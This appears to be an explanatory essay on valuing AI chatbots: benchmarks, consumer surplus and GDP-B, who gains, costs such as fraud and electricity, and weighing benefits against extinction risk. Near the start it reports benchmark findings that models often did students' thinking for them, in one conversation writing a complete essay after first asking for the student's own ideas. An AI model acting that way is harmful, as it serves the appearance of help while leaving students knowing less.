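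Models scored worst on learning and skills, at 45.9% for good behaviour and 16.3% for avoiding bad behaviour, often because they did the student's thinking. The two benchmarks conflict most clearly here. LifeVal's valuations include $190 billion a year for education, including help with research and homework, so a finished essay may count as a success on LifeVal and a failure on the other benchmark. Willingness to pay doesn't show which is right, because a student may gladly pay for help that leaves them knowing less.

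Simulation lets researchers put every model in the same situation and test how a chatbot responds to a teenager in crisis without putting a real teenager at risk. Long conversations also reveal problems that single answers don't. In one conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but eventually wrote a complete essay.

Experts rated 81.4% of a sample of conversations as realistic and agreed with the AI judge in 80.5% of assessments. An outside panel's majority view matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, but its members often disagreed with each other. This disagreement is as much a problem with the concepts as with the judge, since reasonable people differ on when advice becomes a value judgment.

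MIT Media Lab says the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If models misbehave in 47% of stress tests but only one real conversation in 1,000 involves similar pressure, the behaviour would occur in about one conversation in 2,000. Because the users are simulated, the scores also don't measure effects on people, such as whether a student fails an exam or a user becomes less lonely.

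The benchmark has no overall weighting, so readers can focus on the measures that matter to them. But averaging across measures still gives each one a weight. MIT Media Lab's *Open Submission* invites outside experts to propose behaviours that a judge can mark as present or absent. In an average of these marks, a chatbot calling a user by a pet name could count as much as it failing to respond to a suicide threat, and a topic that attracts many proposals would gain weight.

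### Checking scores against real use

Developers already have users, so they can test whether a higher score means better results for those users. Suppose a company's new model scores 8 points higher than its old one at writing letters to landlords. The company could randomly assign each tenant who agrees to take part to the old or new model, then ask two months later whether they got their deposit back.

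If 60% of tenants recovered their deposits with the old model and 64% did with the new one, the 8 points would correspond to 40 extra deposits recovered per 1,000 tenants. To detect a difference of that size reliably, the company would need about 2,300 tenants in each group, which is a lot for a university but few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. By adding a third group without a chatbot, the company could measure the benefit of having one at all, though some people in that group would use a rival company's chatbot.

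Tenants who lost may be less likely to answer a follow-up survey. The company could offer everyone a small payment for answering and ask tenants what the landlord decided rather than what they thought of the chatbot. Before seeing the result, it should also commit to publishing it, because a company that can choose will tend to publish the trials that went well.

An evaluator would need such trials for only a sample of tasks. If higher scores are associated with more recovered deposits, accepted benefit claims and correct tax returns, the evaluator can reasonably use the benchmark for the next model. If they aren't, the evaluator should change the rubric before adding more tasks.

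## Adding up the gains and setting them against the costs

The tenant in the first example gained $50 by using a free chatbot, but the template's seller lost $30 in sales. An estimate of the effect on society has to include both. In the 2025 version of *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis, Diewert, Eggers and Fox show how to combine them using their proposed extension of GDP, also called GDP-B. If nothing else changes, recorded spending falls by $30, consumer surplus rises by $50, and GDP-B rises by $20, the value of the hour the tenant saved.

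### How GDP-B turns surplus into growth

The framework treats the arrival of a new good as a price cut. Before chatbots existed, people were in the same position as if chatbots had cost more than anyone would pay. Economists call the lowest such price the reservation price. When a free chatbot appears, its price falls from that level to zero, and GDP-B counts the resulting consumer surplus as growth. Ordinary price indexes miss this drop because they compare only goods that were on sale in both periods. The team estimates the surplus from the payment people would accept to give up a good, as in its experiments on Facebook and smartphone cameras.

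Without the finer points of index numbers, the calculation is:

GDP-B growth ≈ growth in real GDP + (change in consumer surplus / last year's GDP)

The surveys of AI users estimated the surplus at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. The increase of $67 billion is about 0.22% of a $30 trillion economy, so counting it would raise growth from 2% to about 2.2%. The GDP-B team estimated that Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to annual growth. Only changes in the surplus count towards growth, so if the AI surplus were still $183 billion in July 2027, it would add nothing that year, although users would be as well off as before.

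On their tracking page, Brynjolfsson and colleagues split the growth in surplus into a part due to higher valuations, a part due to new users, and a part due to the two combined. Applied to the published figures for July 2025 to March 2026, this method attributes about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase to valuations, $19 billion to new users and $5 billion to the combination. The split depends heavily on the date of the user count. Using the adoption rate from August 2025 instead of February reduces the part due to new users to less than $3 billion.

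The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* objects that adding the surplus from only a few goods distorts the growth rate, because people may be getting less from other goods whose surplus nobody has measured. Suppose people take their technical questions to chatbots, and a free online forum then loses the volunteers who used to answer them. GDP-B would include the chatbots' surplus but not the loss to the forum's remaining users. The post concludes that growth is higher with the free goods included, but that the size of the difference deserves some scepticism. This seems right, and comparisons of levels deserve even more scepticism. The post notes that the older $97 billion estimate for AI is close to the $119 billion that film and sound recording add to American GDP, but warns that the two aren't alike. People also value films at more than the ticket price, and the $119 billion leaves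 that out.

### Which figures can be added

Combining studies makes it easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose a designer would want $120 a month to give up AI. Of this, $20 is for help at home, $60 is for easier working days, and $40 is for the extra commission the designer earns by using AI to win more work. The extra work adds $100 a month to GDP, and the employer pays the commission out of that. Adding $120 and $100 gives $220, but this counts the $40 twice, so the gain is $180.

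The following ledger starts from users' surplus as measured by willingness to accept (WTA):

| Other figure | Add it to users' surplus? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved at home, priced at a wage | No | Users already consider it when they decide what they would accept |
| Longer breaks at work | No | Same reason |
| Extra output at work | Yes, minus what reaches the worker as pay | Workers count their own pay in their WTA |
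| Subscription revenue | Yes, minus the cost of running the models | WTA is already net of the subscription price |
| Sales that older products lose | Subtract, after allowing for costs the sellers save | The user's saving is the seller's loss |
| LifeVal's $1.7 trillion | No | It values a perfect assistant that doesn't exist |
| Effects on people who don't use the tool | Yes, with a minus sign for harms | Users have no reason to include them |

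American employees' share of the time saved at work came to about $63 a month under the assumptions used earlier. Adding this to the mean WTA of $124.50 would give $187.50, but that total would count the same breaks twice. The time figure is therefore useful as a check on the survey estimate rather than an addition to it.

The third row is the hardest to fill in. stevenc81 would move the value of using AI at work from the consumer total to business accounts, and cites the roughly $9 a month that work use adds to the median valuation. But a difference in medians doesn't show how much to subtract from the mean valuation of $124.50. If a fifth of that mean reflected pay that GDP already includes, the total would fall by $34 billion.

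There may not yet be much business output to count among the gains. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI's effects on total productivity growth appear small so far and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, but notes that AI investment was still small when the acceleration began. AI is therefore unlikely to have been its only initial cause. aleximas is more optimistic in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a post updated in March 2026, and attributes part of a large upward revision in the data to AI.

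With effects this small or uncertain, nobody can yet defend a high total by pointing to business output that the surveys missed.

### Who gains

The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives the best evidence on how the value varies between users. These are differences in median monthly valuations in March 2026, with other characteristics held constant:

| Characteristic | Difference in median WTA |
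|---|---|
| Regular rather than infrequent use | +$36.90 |
| Asian | +$19.40 |
| Male | +$9.40 |
| Uses AI for work | +$9.10 |
| One standard deviation older | +$6.00 |
| Has a paid subscription | +$2.90 |

The figure for Asian users is less certain than it looks, because a sample of 1,908 that matches the population probably includes little more than 100 of them, spread over seven offers. The small difference for subscribers is consistent with their paying about $20 a month, because the valuations are net of that price. The demand models also suggested that many subscribers value a plan at only a little more than it costs.

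OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations found that adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults, but in the survey older users wanted more money to give AI up. Older people may take up a chatbot only when they have a good reason to, or the older people who answer online surveys for pay may be unusually keen on technology.

Richer people may receive a disproportionate share of the total benefit, even if a poor user and a rich user each value an AI tool at $100 a month. Among people who already use AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that higher income was only weakly associated with a higher valuation, and education showed no clear link. But Blank and colleagues found in browsing records that richer and younger households were more likely to use ChatGPT. Paid plans probably favour richer people further, since $240 a year is a much larger share of a small income.

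### When a poorer person's dollar counts for more

An extra $100 usually matters more to someone earning $30,000 a year than to someone earning $120,000. Economists can allow for this by multiplying each person's gain by a weight:

Weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

Every dollar counts equally when η is 0, while at 1, doubling someone's income halves the weight of their dollar. For example, if η is 1 and the reference income is $60,000, a dollar counts twice as much for someone earning $30,000 and half as much for someone earning $120,000. The British Treasury's guidance on appraising policies suggests an η of 1.3.

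Suppose all AI users have one of these two incomes. The weighted total then depends on how they share the $172 billion:

| Share going to the poorer group | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $172 billion | $215 billion | $247 billion |
| 25% | $172 billion | $151 billion | $158 billion |
| 10% | $172 billion | $112 billion | $105 billion |

Weighting can therefore raise the total as well as lower it. If valuations vary little with income, the plain dollar figure understates both the good that free access does for poorer people who use it and the loss from an extra year of slow adoption in poorer households.

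Some economists prefer to leave the weights out and let taxes and welfare payments deal with inequality. That is reasonable if the government does redistribute the gains. It is less convincing for a free chatbot, because nobody can tax the surplus its users receive. Anyone who uses weights should also apply them to the costs, which may fall on different people than the gains do.

### Fraud, prices and electricity

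*The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* (Bharwani, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, collects some of those costs. It puts the cost of internet scams and cybercrime to Americans in 2025 at $148 billion, not far below the $172 billion surplus. But this figure covers all online crime, including scams that need no AI. Only the fraud that wouldn't have happened without AI should be counted against the gains. If that is a tenth of the total, it is about $15 billion, and if it is half, $74 billion. The report describes how voice cloning and deepfakes help swindlers impersonate people, which makes some increase very plausible, but it doesn't estimate the share.

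The same problem is worse in the report's mental health figures. The report cites an annual burden of $282 billion from mental illness of all kinds and causes. It also cites a study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have at least moderate depression, but depressed people may turn to chatbots more often. Much of the rest concerns the systems that choose posts for social media feeds. Anyone who subtracts the harm from those systems should also add what users gain from them, which the $172 billion omits because it covers only chatbots and similar tools.

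Evidence on AI and prices is mostly about what companies may be doing. In *Corporations Keep Finding New Ways to Gouge Us* (2026), Lindsay Owens, who co-wrote the report, describes a class action in California. The plaintiffs allege that an AI pricing tool helped more than 1,700 petrol stations coordinate, which raised prices by up to 30 cents a gallon in some markets and cost drivers about $4 billion. No court has established this. Groundwork and two other organisations have also tested prices on the grocery service Instacart. According to the Revolving Door Project, another advocacy group, nearly three-quarters of the items had several prices, with an average gap of 13% between the lowest and the highest. This is direct evidence that prices differed, but it doesn't show that shoppers were overcharged by 13%, because some may have paid less than they would have under a single price.

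Researchers have studied electricity more thoroughly, though they disagree. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) summarises a Cornell study that linked $8.25 billion of grid costs in 2025 to the growth of data centres on four large American grids. The data centres paid 38%, and residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion, partly because many grids divide costs by past consumption and a data centre that hasn't been built yet has none. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share. If the whole $5.13 billion fell on people whose costs count double, as in the earlier example, it would count as $10.3 billion.

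Three other studies measured household electricity prices. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) describes one, Bot Mutiny describes another by two researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), and EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, published the third. The last column applies each estimate to a monthly bill of $150:

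| Study | What changed | Effect on household prices | Change in bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Data centres arrived | +2.1% | +$3.15 |
| USC | A utility's data-centre capacity doubled | +0.62% | +$0.93 |
| EPRI | Data-centre capacity doubled | −3.5% | −$5.25 |

Prices can fall because a big new customer can help to pay a grid's large fixed costs. EPRI tried to isolate the effect of data centres by using the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which influenced where companies later built data centres but should have little other effect on today's electricity prices. MIT and USC also disagree about where prices rose. MIT found the largest increase, 5.6%, at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives, while USC found increases mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities.

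Even at the MIT estimate of $38 a year each, about 130 million households would pay only around $5 billion more a year for electricity, and some of that is due to data centres doing work other than AI. That is small next to $172 billion, but households that never use AI would pay the extra $38 without getting the benefits of using it. The cost may also grow. In a Dallas Fed model reported by EconoTimes, data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% by 2025 and would raise them by 12.3% by 2028. Roughly half of the extra payments to generators would go to power plants whose own costs hadn't risen, so that half is a loss to customers but not to society as a whole.

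Other prices have risen along with electricity prices. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips, and that software prices had also risen, perhaps partly because of added AI features. Together, these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

### Krugman and Smith on what Americans get

The economist Paul Krugman (2026) thinks ordinary people get almost nothing in return for such costs. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, he calls AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" and bases his argument mostly on jobs. Employment in the industry category that includes data centres has fallen since ChatGPT came out. Business construction spending has been flat despite the investment boom, partly because about two-thirds of the money for a large AI campus goes on computing equipment, most of it imported. Krugman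 adds that the boom has helped push up interest rates.

The economics writer Noah Smith replied a week later in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (2026). Smith objects that Krugman looked at construction spending rather than construction jobs, which have risen since late 2022, both in number and as a share of the workforce. The trades that data centres need have gained most, and construction workers' real wages have also risen. He also accuses Krugman of ignoring the boom's benefits to consumers, public finances and the wider economy.

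Smith's argument about construction workers is more convincing, though total employment in construction depends on many things besides data centres. Smith also mentions Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine, but this is weak evidence about AI in 2026.

Both of them give jobs too much weight as a benefit. An electrician who earns $100,000 at a data centre and would otherwise have earned $90,000 at a hospital gains $10,000, not $100,000, and the hospital has to wait for an electrician. Krugman makes a related point in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), published two weeks after Smith's reply. AI investment is displacing investment in housing and factories, which employs far more people per dollar, so Krugman expects wages to grow more slowly.

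This is a more serious challenge to the benefits than the missing construction jobs. American wages and salaries total roughly $13 trillion a year. If the boom left them 1% lower than they would otherwise have been, workers would lose $130 billion, about three-quarters of the estimated surplus from AI tools. Owners of capital would receive part of that, so society's loss would be smaller, but most workers own little capital. But Krugman's claim that AI does nothing for ordinary Americans can't be right if the surveys are even roughly correct. Even a tenth of the estimated surplus would be about $150 a year per user.

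The economist Diane Coyle offers a better standard than jobs. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), she complains that economists study how much AI could raise productivity but rarely ask what that productivity is for. "Economic value is a moral metric, not a technical one", Coyle writes, meaning that it depends on people's needs and not on what a machine can do.

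Coyle's examples also show why a successful technology may be hard to see in GDP. Between the mid-19th and the late 20th century, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP, although hardly anything would function without it. If AI follows the same path, its share of spending could shrink while its users' surplus keeps growing. Coyle's standard also makes it harder to claim large benefits for AI, because a model that solves problems few people have adds little value, however impressive it is.

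### Why people who use AI may want it slowed

Most Americans are wary of AI. In a Wall Street Journal poll from September 2026, which Krugman cites, 28% wanted the technology to move full speed ahead, and everyone else wanted it slowed or stopped, at least temporarily. Fortune (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten opposed an AI data centre near their home, mainly because it would use local resources. Earlier in 2026 people worried most about jobs, but *Roundup #89* (Smith, 2026) cites polling by Echelon Insights in which they worried more about AI becoming too powerful to control.

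Some of these critics must use AI themselves. About 56% of adults used it in late 2025. Even if the other 44% all wanted AI slowed or stopped, the remaining 28 points of the 72% who want this would have to be users, which is half of all users. This is only a rough minimum, because the surveys cover slightly different groups.

People can consistently want $100 to give up a chatbot and also want AI development to slow down, because slowing development wouldn't take away the chatbot they already have. The valuation question is also about losing access while everyone else keeps it, and the TikTok experiment showed how different the answer can be when everyone would lose access together. A poll can reveal that people see costs that their own valuations of a chatbot leave out, but it can't show how large those costs are, because someone who is slightly uneasy and someone who is terrified may choose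 the same answer. Researchers could measure those costs in a survey by asking people how much they would pay, or want to receive, for a year's delay in more powerful models.

### Would counting benefits change a risk assessment?

Benefits can affect what a developer or a government does about a risk, such as how long it delays a model or how many requests it blocks, but they shouldn't affect the estimate of the risk itself. If a model makes it 1% more likely that an attacker succeeds in making a pathogen, that remains true however many people the model helps.

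The relevant benefit is then the difference the decision makes, which is usually much smaller than the total. Suppose a new model would raise users' surplus by 10%. Delaying it for three months would cost them about $4.3 billion, not the $43 billion they get from AI in that time, because they could keep using the old model. Similarly, a safeguard that blocks one request in a thousand deprives users of far less than the model's whole value, though the blocked requests may be unusually valuable to the scientists who made them.

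To compare such a cost with a risk to life, economists use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, applies a value of about $10 million to the risk that AI causes human extinction. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than American GDP per person. In a fuller model that allows for safety spending to fail, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety is often justified, even if the model gives no weight to future generations.

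At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Dividing this by a benefit gives the cut in extinction risk that would justify giving the benefit up:

| What users would give up | Value | Cut in risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% better model, for three months | $4.3 billion | 1 in 790,000 |
| All AI tools, for one year | $172 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
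| All AI tools, for 30 years, without discounting | $5.2 trillion | 1 in 660 |

Estimates of the risk are often larger than these numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and experts on AI risk gave a median of 3%. Spread evenly over the years, these are about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600 a year. Even at the superforecasters' lower estimate, the expected yearly loss roughly equals the yearly surplus, counting only American lives. But those forecasts cover all future AI, and it's doubtful that taking today's chatbots away from tenants and students would reduce the danger much.

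Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), deals with much larger benefits. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society decides how many years to run it. A year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI adds 10% of consumption and has an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so society should continue. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less compared with staying alive. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the gain and the expected loss are then equal.

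How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

The acceptable risk of extinction ranges from one in three to about one in forty, depending on γ, which describes how much a rich person enjoys another dollar. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Longer lives may matter more than all the everyday help with letters and recipes. About three million Americans die each year. At $10 million per death prevented, preventing 1% of those deaths would be worth $300 billion a year, well above the estimated surplus from AI tools.

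The main reason to measure benefits and catastrophic risk on the same scale is that every decision to release or delay a model trades one against the other. A regulator who refuses to do the calculation still accepts some risk for some benefit, but nobody can check whether the trade was sensible. The calculation also shows which numbers matter. Halving the consumer surplus halves the risk worth accepting, but estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

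That last point is also a reason not to use a single scale. Subtracting an expected loss from $172 billion would give a total that looks precise but depends almost entirely on someone's guess about extinction. The value of a statistical life is based on small risks to individuals, and a person who would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,000 would not accept certain death for $10 million. Scaling up that value therefore probably understates the loss from large risks. The calculation also leaves out future generations and everyone outside the United States, and it treats the users' gains as compensation for people who never agreed to the risk.

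Break-even risks, like those in the table of what users would give up, avoid the worst of these problems because they don't require agreement on a probability first. A regulator considering a three-month delay could publish the estimated cost to users and the reduction in risk that would justify the delay. It could then ask safety researchers whether three more months of testing would plausibly achieve that reduction.
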